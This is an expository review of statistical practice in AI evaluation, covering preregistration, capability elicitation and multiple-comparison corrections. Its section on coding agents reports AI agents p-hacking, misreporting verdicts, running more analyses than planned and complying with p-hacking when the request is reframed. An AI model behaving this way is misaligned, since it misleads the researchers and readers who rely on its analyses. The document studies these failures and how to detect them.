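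Reviewers seldom compare a paper with its registration. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a review of sports science, cites a study of 201 registered papers in the PLOS journals in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration and 10% discussed how it related to the paper. It also cites an examination of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. The evidence therefore favours detailed plans that somebody enforces, while registration alone seems to do little beyond encouraging larger samples.

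### Running the study on the next model

The most direct evidence from AI research comes from Thomas and colleagues, who tested their protocol of registering a study before running it on the next model. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as human or AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so a finding that many were AI-written would be false. In the other, a model judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories in each of 100 food diaries. Nobody had tried to change the diarists' eating between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time.

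The researchers acted as if they wanted to find an effect. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four developers, varying the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. Some prompts favoured the desired answer, for instance by suggesting that people might choose healthier food on the second day. A configuration counted as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released.

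| Test | Successful p-hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Their own registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | not reported |

The first two rows mostly cover models that already existed, and they include the seven cases in the third row. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of p-hacks when a simulated cheat registered the configuration that had worked best so far. It blocked at least half when all the models came from one developer, though those single-developer groups were small. The protocol didn't seem to suppress true effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second run on the original model. The median wait for a new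 model was about ten days.

The food-diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. A judge that tossed a coin for each of 100 diaries would reach it about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that significance at 0.05 would require 59%, and only 2 of the 44 p-hacks reached that. About a quarter of all usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about three quarters of the p-hacks would fail to carry over, which is almost exactly what happened. Many of these p-hacks may have been flukes that any second run on new diaries would have exposed.

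The peer reviews are more informative because 26% of the p-hacks carried over between successive models, even though only about 12% of combinations crossed the threshold. Some configurations therefore probably exploited a weakness that the models shared. A researcher using one of these configurations could follow the protocol exactly and still report a false finding.

Waiting for a new model without committing to a method would work less well. Four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one successful p-hack, and a researcher free to search would have found it.

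In both tasks the model was used to measure something other than itself, so if two models gave different answers about the same reviews, at least one was wrong. A failed transfer is harder to interpret when the model itself is being studied. Suppose the institute finds that helper-4.1 flatters users more when they mention a professional title, registers the test, and sees no such effect in helper-4.2. The original finding may have been false, or the developer may have trained the behaviour away. The institute should therefore also repeat the test on helper-4.1, with new prompts and a sample large enough to detect the effect. If the effect reappears, the versions probably differ, and if it doesn't, the original finding was probably false.

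The protocol suits the institute's AI judge better because the judge is an instrument. The institute could register its comparison of the two versions and have the next eligible model score the responses.

### Objections to registration

Some researchers think that registration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Horton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that registration can restrain researchers when cost no longer does. Meta-analyses, which pool published studies, offer a precedent, because registries for them have wide support even though reanalysing the literature costs almost nothing. The original researchers already know what they tried, whereas sceptical readers have to test other prompts and models themselves. Reruns are cheap enough to allow this, but Vaccaro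 doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do it.

A researcher can also explore first and register afterwards. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He examines all ten, drops the hypothesis that fails, registers the one that fits and then tests it on the same soldiers. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this, but it would also allow only one registered study per dataset, and most papers on language technology reuse existing datasets. One of the two speakers in their dialogue replies that pressure to build new test sets would be good. This reply is convincing for tests of model behaviour, where new prompts are fairly easy to write.

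A researcher might register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. These measures make such selective reporting harder, but a researcher could still spread the plans over several registries.

Researchers can register a range of set-ups to answer the objection that any single one is arbitrary, but they then need a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro mentions two options, pooling the results and reporting the worst case. The institute's new version could be less sycophantic on average over ten wordings but no better under the least favourable one, so the plan has to specify which result would count as an improvement.

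Registration might also discourage unexpected discoveries. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study which found that a multilingual model transferred knowledge even between languages with different scripts, and most easily between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance all the patterns that turned out to matter. If registration became prestigious, supervisors might steer students away from such exploratory work. The usual reply is that researchers remain free to explore.

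*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test of this worry in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the two groups similarly on novelty and creativity, but rated the registered reports much higher on rigour. The test covered only completed papers, so it would have missed any bold project abandoned because it was hard to register.

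The deepest disagreement is over whether pre-registration makes a result more credible at all. Szollosi and colleagues argue that if a prediction follows only loosely from a theory, testing the prediction provides little evidence about the theory, whether or not the prediction was registered. Devezer and colleagues argue that an analysis chosen after seeing the data can still be valid if the calculation accounts for that choice. Mark Rubin questions the distinction between hypotheses made before and after the results are known. According to Søgaard and colleagues, he asks how to classify a hypothesis that a researcher finds in older literature only after running the experiment.

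Daniël Lakens defends pre-registration because it lets readers judge how severe a test was. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably have failed. On this view, pre-registration does not improve the test itself.

The critics are right that pre-registration can't fix a poor question. The institute could register the hypothesis that its new version is sycophantic in fewer than half of its responses, and almost any version would pass. But Lakens's argument is strong for experiments on language models, where a researcher can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon and leave no record. Without a registered plan, a reader who sees only a p-value of 0.02 can't tell whether it came from the first attempt or the hundredth.

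### When evaluators must adjust the prompts

*Capability elicitation* means trying to find the most a model can do. Evaluators testing whether a model could break into a computer network rewrite prompts, add tools and fix faults between runs, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Holding them to one pre-registered prompt would make false negatives about dangerous abilities more likely.

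Unrestricted adjustment, however, inflates the score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% with each of 20 prompts, and evaluators try each prompt on 100 tasks. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average, and reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by almost a third.

The remedy is to divide the tasks at random into a development set and a confirmation set before starting. The evaluators adjust whatever they like on the development set, then freeze the set-up and run it once on the confirmation set, where the lucky prompt should fall back to about 30%. They can register the division, the effort they will spend on development, the rule for choosing the final set-up and the analysis of the confirmation results without predicting which prompt will work. If they are comparing two versions, the plan should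 give both the same development effort, because otherwise the version that received more may look more capable.

If the frozen set-up breaks on the confirmation set and the evaluators fix it using that set, the set becomes development data, so they should keep extra tasks in reserve.

A confirmation set can't correct for a prompt that nobody thought of, so the 30% is what this amount of effort achieved and may be well below the model's limit. If the model produced a working attack even once during development, and the evaluators verified it, they have shown that the model can produce one. They should report that success alongside the confirmed rate, even if the rate is low.

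### AI agents that analyse the data

Researchers increasingly use *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run their own code, to analyze data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, used coding agents regularly. Gunsilius et al. gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, so the rates may be lower under neutral instructions.

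Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which tests to run, and so which to count, after looking at the data. Their descriptions of their own conduct were also unreliable. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working on a well-known minimum-wage dataset, kept to the same analysis whatever the data showed.

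Agents can reach false conclusions without encouragement. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined cases in which agents reported an effect in data that contained none. In most cases, the agent either misunderstood statistical significance, sometimes treating a high p-value as strong evidence, or tried several models and based its conclusion on the most significant one.

An agent can also run an acceptable analysis and then misreport what it means. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When instructed to look for support for the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Codex's verdicts did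 not shift like this. Claude Code also ran more analyses than its written plan specified in every run, averaging 2.6 times as many. A plan for an agent should therefore include the decision rule, for example that four of six estimates must be negative and significant, and a person or a separate program should apply it.

Agents sometimes refuse a plain request to p-hack. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Asher and colleagues that an agent may comply if the user instead asks for valid reasons to drop the inconvenient data. The paper describes a company whose staff use an agent to compare versions of a product. The company now audits finished sessions for signs of p-hacking, such as searching across many measures, excluding data after the results are in, and extending an experiment after its results have been read.

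Unlike a human analyst, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-values. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They then divide its rate of choosing that analysis on subsamples where the p-value is at least as favourable as the original by its rate over all subsamples. They call this ratio λ. By Bayes' rule, the p-value that allows for the agent's selection is

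corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

If the institute's agent reports a p-value of 0.02 and is three times as likely to choose that test when the result looks this good, the method corrects the value to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The method is a practical example of the point Devezer and colleagues make.

The correction assumes that the agent's choices settle into a stable pattern as the data grow, and that the data didn't influence how the researcher wrote the prompt. If the researcher rewords the prompt after each disappointing answer, rerunning the agent can't reproduce the researcher's part in the selection. Registering the prompt before the agent sees the data would at least show whether the wording changed.

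## Bonferroni and other corrections for multiple comparisons

A registered plan stops the institute from adding or dropping tests after it has seen the results, but the plan itself may contain many tests. If no effect exists and each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m

For the institute's five behaviours this gives the 23% mentioned earlier, and for 20 tests it gives 64%. The number of comparisons between models grows even faster, because k models form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair at 0.05 will find 2.25 false differences on average.

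Corrections for multiple comparisons differ in which overall error rate they limit and what they assume about how the tests are related.

### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

Both error rates apply to a *family of tests*, the set of tests that researchers correct together. Here the family is the tests of the five behaviours, although which tests belong in a family is often debatable.

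The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. If the institute controls it at 5% and repeats the whole study many times, at most 5% of those studies will contain any false positive.

The *false discovery rate* is the share of declared effects that are false positives, averaged over repeated studies. If a study declares R effects and V of them do not exist, its share is V/R, or zero if it declares none. A team that controls the rate at 5% and declares about 200 effects per study should average at most about ten false positives per study, though a single study may have many more. Colquhoun calculated a different share, which covers separate tests across a field.

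When no effect exists, every declared effect is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects exist, the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that controls only this rate can declare more effects. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human annotators, uses family-wise control for its six pairwise tests. It uses false-discovery control only to check whether its conclusions depend on the stricter standard.

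### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests the institute would use 0.01 instead of 0.05. The justification is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and that the overall threshold is α. Each true null has a probability of at most α/m of producing a false positive, so

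P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The proof holds however the tests depend on each other. If two false positives occur together, the sum counts that occasion twice, so it can only overestimate the chance of at least one false positive.

That double counting is also why Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary. With five independent tests and no real effects, the true family-wise error rate is 4.9%. If the five tests always gave identical results, it would be 1%, and the institute could safely have used 0.05 for each.

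The institute can get the same result by multiplying each p-value by five and keeping the threshold at 0.05. It should also widen its confidence intervals, using 99% intervals for five comparisons. The interval for the fall in sycophancy from 20% to 16% would then run from −0.4 to 8.4 percentage points instead of 0.6 to 7.4, so it would include zero.

The Bonferroni threshold becomes very small when many models are compared. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models, which form 120 pairs. Correcting for all 120 gives a threshold of about 0.0004. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, the Italian model EngGPT2 solved 50.0% and GPT-5 nano solved 86.7%. An ordinary t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.002, but the study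 did not count the difference as significant.

### Holm, Hochberg and Benjamini–Hochberg

Three other procedures rank the p-values and give each its own threshold. Suppose the institute now compares helper-4.2 with a later version, helper-4.3, and registers all five behaviours as equally important. Its tests give p-values of 0.004 for sycophancy, 0.011 for unsupported claims, 0.028 for over-refusal, 0.045 for deception and 0.20 for unsafe compliance.

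Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m.
2. If it is at or below that threshold, declare the effect and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop and declare none of the remaining effects.

Sycophancy passes (p = 0.004, threshold 0.01), and so do unsupported claims (p = 0.011, threshold 0.0125). Over-refusal fails (p = 0.028, threshold 0.0167), so the institute stops there and declares two effects. With Bonferroni, it would have declared only the sycophancy effect.

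Holm's procedure, like Bonferroni, controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, then when the procedure reaches the first true one, it has rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones. At least m₀ hypotheses remain, so the threshold, which is α divided by the number remaining, is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one true null to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α.

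Holm is also never less powerful than Bonferroni. Its first threshold is the same and the later ones are higher, so any p-value small enough for Bonferroni is small enough for Holm. The gain can be modest. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) ran 2,496 tests in 16 families of 156. Of these, 1,400 were significant under Holm and 1,347 under Bonferroni, compared with 1,798 without correction.

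Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the other end:

1. Compare the largest p-value with α.
2. If it is above that threshold, compare the next largest with α/2, then the next with α/3, and so on.
3. At the first p-value at or below its threshold, declare that effect and every effect with a smaller p-value.

In the example, 0.20, 0.045 and 0.028 all fail and 0.011 passes, so the institute again declares two effects. But the procedures can give different results. With two tests and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the institute would declare neither effect under Holm, because 0.03 is above 0.025, but both under Hochberg, because 0.04 is below 0.05.

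Hochberg's extra power depends on assuming the *Simes inequality*. It holds if, among m true nulls, the probability that the k-th smallest p-value is at or below kα/m for at least one k is at most α. Independent tests satisfy it, as do many positively correlated ones, but some negatively correlated one-sided tests do not. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics this probability is at most e × α, or 13.6% when α is 0.05, whatever the correlations. It is still unknown whether that bound can be lowered to α.

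The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead:

1. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with kα/m, for every k.
2. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold.
3. Declare that effect and every effect with a smaller p-value.

The five thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Over-refusal passes (0.028 against 0.03), but deception (0.045 against 0.04) and unsafe compliance fail, so the institute declares three effects. An effect can be declared even if it misses its own threshold. If the p-value for unsupported claims had been 0.025, above its threshold of 0.02, the institute would still have declared that effect because over-refusal passes.

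A rough calculation explains these thresholds. If none of the five effects existed, a cut-off of 0.028 would produce 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 false positives on average. The institute declares three effects at that cut-off, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.14/3, or 4.7%. Including deception would raise the cut-off to 0.045 and the estimated share to 0.225/4, or 5.6%, which is over the limit.

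| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm and Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Over-refusal | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Deception | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Unsafe compliance | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Effects declared | 4 without correction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

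### When Benjamini–Hochberg can fail

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for independent tests and for tests with a particular kind of positive dependence. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that control can fail for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed statistics, contrary to what statisticians had widely believed for about twenty years. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the argument in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one hidden random factor influences all the tests. At some values of this factor, the real effects become easier to detect, which loosens the procedure's threshold at the same time as the true nulls produce more small p-values. With a nominal rate of 1%, the actual false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

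Other constructions inflate the false discovery rate (FDR) more. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at a nominal 5% the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. These constructions were designed to raise the FDR. In a milder example from Wei, with 199 weakly correlated true nulls and one real effect, the FDR at a nominal 5% was 4.97% for two-sided tests.

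Researchers who want a guarantee under any dependence between the tests can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For five tests this sum is 2.28, so the thresholds become 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175 and 0.0219. Only sycophancy passes, as under Bonferroni. If the institute keeps the ordinary thresholds instead, the false discovery rate still can't exceed 2.28 × 5% = 11.4% under any dependence.

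### Getting each p-value right first

A correction can't fix a p-value that comes from the wrong test. In most AI evaluations the models answer the same questions, and an unpaired test ignores this. Suppose the institute's first two versions had answered the same 1,000 prompts, again with 200 and 160 sycophantic responses, and that both were sycophantic on 110 of them. Then only the old version was sycophantic on 90 prompts, and only the new one on 50. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, calculates how often a fair coin would split those 140 prompts at least as unevenly as 90 to 50. The p-value is about 0.0009, compared with 0.02 for the unpaired test, and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests.

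The benefit depends on how similarly the models respond. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at 0.05 with either paired or unpaired tests. Only three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, and one of those had a p-value of 0.0034 under another defensible analysis, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

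Questions can also come in clusters, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so these questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error of a model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored clustering. Bonferroni does not correct for ignored clustering. If the standard error of a difference is too small by a factor of 1.4, a test with a threshold of 0.01 has a real false-positive rate of about 6.6%, and the family-wise error rate over five tests could reach 33%.

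Repeated runs cause the same problem. If the institute collected five responses to each of 200 prompts, it would have 1,000 responses but only 200 independent prompts. The simplest remedy is to average the five scores for each prompt and analyse the 200 averages. Chandrahas instead resamples whole clusters when calculating confidence intervals, so that responses to the same prompt stay together.

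With small samples, the choice of confidence interval also matters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets by repeatedly drawing 20 tickets from a set of 120. The eight prompts form 28 pairs. Arawjo used *bootstrap* confidence intervals, which come from resampling the data, and widened them with the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. In about 90% of draws, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference. With intervals designed for paired yes-or-no data and the same correction, this happened in 0.6% of draws.

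### Correlated tests and resampling

The tests in an AI evaluation are seldom independent, even when each p-value is correct. If one model happens to do well on the chosen questions, it will look better in every comparison that includes it. The institute's five tests are correlated because the judge scores the same responses for all five behaviours, and a response that flatters the user may also contain unsupported claims.

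Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Over 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent. Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%, so it was only slightly stricter than necessary. A single test for any difference among the four models had a false positive rate of 5.2%, but it can't identify which models differ.

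Resampling methods estimate the correlation from the data and set the threshold accordingly. For its five behaviours, the institute could use the *minP* method:

1. Shuffle the version labels at random among the 2,000 responses, keeping each response's five scores together.
2. Calculate the five p-values for the shuffled data and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use as the threshold the value that only 5% of the recorded minimums reach or fall below.

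Shuffling removes any real difference between the versions but preserves the correlations between behaviours. The threshold would be about 0.01, as with Bonferroni, if the five tests were independent, and 0.05 if they always agreed. In practice it will be between the two.

If both versions had answered the same prompts, the institute would instead swap the labels within each pair of responses with probability one half. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a study of word order, uses this kind of swap for pairs of values from different languages. It describes minP as the analogue of Bonferroni. In a step-down version, which corresponds to Holm, researchers set aside the effects already declared and calculate a new threshold for the rest.

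### Simulations of the correction methods

Arawjo compared ten corrections with each other and with no correction, using simulated evaluations of 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts on the same questions. The scores were pass or fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Arawjo ran each combination of settings 500 times, with sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 questions. The simulated data included awkward cases, such as models that passed only 2% of the time.

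Arawjo measured false positives in simulations where the groups did not differ. Power was the share of simulations in which the best group differed significantly from every other group. The table gives averages over all sample sizes and numbers of groups.

| Method | False positives, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | False positives, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
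| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano–Wolf and Westfall–Young are step-down resampling methods. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical connections between the hypotheses. If models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. After rejecting the first of the three null hypotheses, Shaffer's procedure therefore compares the next p-value with 0.05, where Holm's would use 0.025. The method suits comparisons between models but would not help with the institute's five behaviours, which have no such connections.

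Bonferroni was conservative, and became more so as the number of groups grew. On continuous scores, its false-positive rate fell from 4.2% with three groups to 2.3% with 20, while Westfall–Young stayed close to 5%. Methods that use the correlation between tests gained only about two percentage points of power over Bonferroni, and almost nothing over Shaffer. Hochberg gained 0.1 percentage points over Holm, which hardly justifies its additional assumption.

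Small samples also made Bonferroni stricter. Its false-positive rate was only 0.2% with 15 pass-or-fail questions, because so few questions can produce only a few possible p-values, but rose to 3.8% with 1,000 questions.

Benjamini–Hochberg was the most powerful method in the table, but its low false-positive rates come from simulations with no real differences, where the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same. When some differences are real, its family-wise error rate can be higher. Suppose 10 of 20 independent tests concern effects so large that their p-values are always tiny, and the other ten effects don't exist. The procedure will declare one of those ten effects if its p-value is at or below 11 × 0.05/20 = 0.0275, and the chance that at least one will have such a p-value is 24%.

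Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer for fewer. On real pass-or-fail benchmark data with ten questions, Romano–Wolf's false-positive rate reached 7.8%. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer at any sample size if any group has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. This exception matters for safety evaluations, where a model may do something dangerous only two or three times in a thousand attempts.

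## Which tests to correct together, and the risk of missing real dangers

Every correction starts from the number of tests in the family, and no formula supplies that number. Researchers have to choose it, and their choice can decide whether a result counts as significant. In the comparison of helper-4.2 with helper-4.3, the p-value for sycophancy was 0.004. Suppose that the institute compares three pairs of versions in the same paper and publishes four such papers a year. It could then correct in at least four ways:

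| Rule | Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hypothesis | Sycophancy in this comparison | 1 | 0.05 |
| Per claim | The five behaviours in this comparison | 5 | 0.01 |
| Per paper | Five behaviours in three comparisons | 15 | 0.0033 |
| Per programme | A year's papers | 60 | 0.0008 |

The change in sycophancy is significant if the institute corrects per hypothesis or per claim, but not if it corrects per paper or per programme.

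All four rules have drawbacks. If the institute never corrects and no effects exist, it has a 95% chance of at least one false positive in a year of 60 independent tests. Correcting per paper rewards researchers who spread their results over several short papers. Correcting per programme requires an arbitrary boundary, since the institute could just as well count five years of tests or include other institutes. Correcting per claim avoids these problems, but only if the researchers state exactly what they are claiming.

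### Joint and separate claims

In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that the need for a correction depends on whether researchers make a joint claim or separate ones. Suppose the institute claims that the two versions differ on at least one of the five behaviours. Any one significant result would support this joint claim, so the institute has five chances to be wrong and should correct. If it instead makes a separate claim about each behaviour, each claim rests on one test with a 5% error rate, however many other claims are reported. Rubin therefore sees no need to correct separate claims, because doing so reduces statistical power in order to prevent errors in a joint claim that the researchers never make.

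Rubin (2026) explains in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that a claim about all five behaviours needs no correction either. If the versions are the same on one behaviour, the institute can wrongly claim a difference on all five only if that behaviour's test gives a false positive, which has a probability of at most 5%. Such a claim is hard to establish, though, because five independent tests that each have a power of 0.8 will all detect a difference only 33% of the time.

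Rubin also holds that a corrected joint test supports only the joint claim and can't identify which behaviour changed. This is true of a single overall test, but Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive among all the effects declared significant, so the institute may name the behaviours that showed those effects.

Rubin argues against the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who bases the error rate on everything the researchers did, including tests they never reported. If they run 20 independent tests and publish the only significant result, the relevant error rate is 64% for Mayo and 5% for Rubin. Rubin concedes that hiding the other 19 results may bias people's wider conclusions. Mayo's figure seems more useful to a reader here, because the researchers would have published whichever result was significant. Rubin's reasoning works better for a registered list of separate claims whose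 results all appear in the paper.

Two 2026 papers differ in which tests they correct together. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared what human project managers said at 199 points in design meetings with what a Llama model wrote when given the same preceding conversation. It corrected across five confirmatory measures, using a threshold of 0.01, and all five differences were significant. The largest p-value was 0.00415, for the use of hedging and empathetic words, so that difference would not have been significant if the paper had corrected across 13 tests.

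Khan and colleagues left a sixth measure, directiveness, out of the family because their classifier agreed with human ratings only at chance level. They still reported its p-value of 0.718, so readers can check that the exclusion did not hide a finding. They also corrected the checks on prompt wording and temperature in separate families so that these checks would not weaken the main tests.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) tested whether three models gave different advice to users whose Chilean names suggested high or low social status. The study controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across the nine subject areas, three models and various metrics. Most overall effects were small and not significant. The clearest differences were in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status users,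 Qwen-2.5 did the opposite and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference.

Nine areas and three models give 27 tests per metric, which would produce more than one false positive on average at a threshold of 0.05. The two differences in tone had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after correction for 27 tests. A difference in how helpful an AI judge found GPT-4o mini's answers might not, because its p-value was reported only as below 0.05. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that patterns across areas are descriptive, yet they conclude that the bias is "real and detectable". The evidence supports that conclusion much better for tone than for helpfulness.

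### The cost in power

A larger family makes real effects harder to detect. The table shows how power falls for a test that has a power of 0.80 at a threshold of 0.05.

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Power with the same sample | Sample needed for a power of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.41 | 1.9 times |

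With 20 behaviours, the institute would need about 1,900 responses per version instead of 1,000. It can probably afford this when a response costs a fraction of a cent. The cost matters more when each trial is a long task for an AI agent or when people score the results. If the institute keeps to 1,000 responses per version, it is more likely to miss a real change of the stated size than to find it.

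### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Lower power is particularly worrying in tests for dangerous behaviour. Suppose the old version deceives users in 50 of 1,000 responses and the new one in 73. The p-value is about 0.03, which the institute would treat as a warning if deception were the only behaviour tested. After a Bonferroni correction for five behaviours, it would report no significant increase. A developer who wanted a clean report could add 15 harmless behaviours to the family and lower the threshold to 0.0025.

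*The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, which draws on work by Greenland, mentions an airport metal detector as a case where correction can be counterproductive, because the search has a specific target and a miss could be disastrous.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that Bonferroni makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than false negatives. The institute's figures illustrate both conditions. Suppose 10 of 100 tested behaviours have become worse, and each test has a power of 0.8 without correction. Correcting in families of five reduces expected false alarms from 4.5 to 0.9 but increases expected missed dangers from 2 to 4.1. Correction is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false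 alarm. If only one behaviour in 100 has become worse, that threshold rises to about 19 times.

Greenland and Hofman add that these conditions should hold for everyone affected. The delay from a false alarm mainly hurts the developer, while a missed danger may harm people who had no part in choosing the threshold.

Drug regulators treat evidence about safety differently from evidence that a drug works. ICH E9, the statistical guideline for clinical trials that regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan adopted in 1998, recommends descriptive statistics and confidence intervals for most safety data. It accepts corrections when researchers formally test safety outcomes, but warns that false negatives are usually the greater concern. Some researchers apply similar reasoning outside trials. *Drug-target Mendelian randomization analysis supports lowering plasma ANGPTL3, ANGPTL4,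 and APOC3 levels* used genetic data to predict the effects of possible heart drugs, and corrected for 40 comparisons when looking for benefits but not when looking for signs of swollen lymph nodes, a possible side effect.

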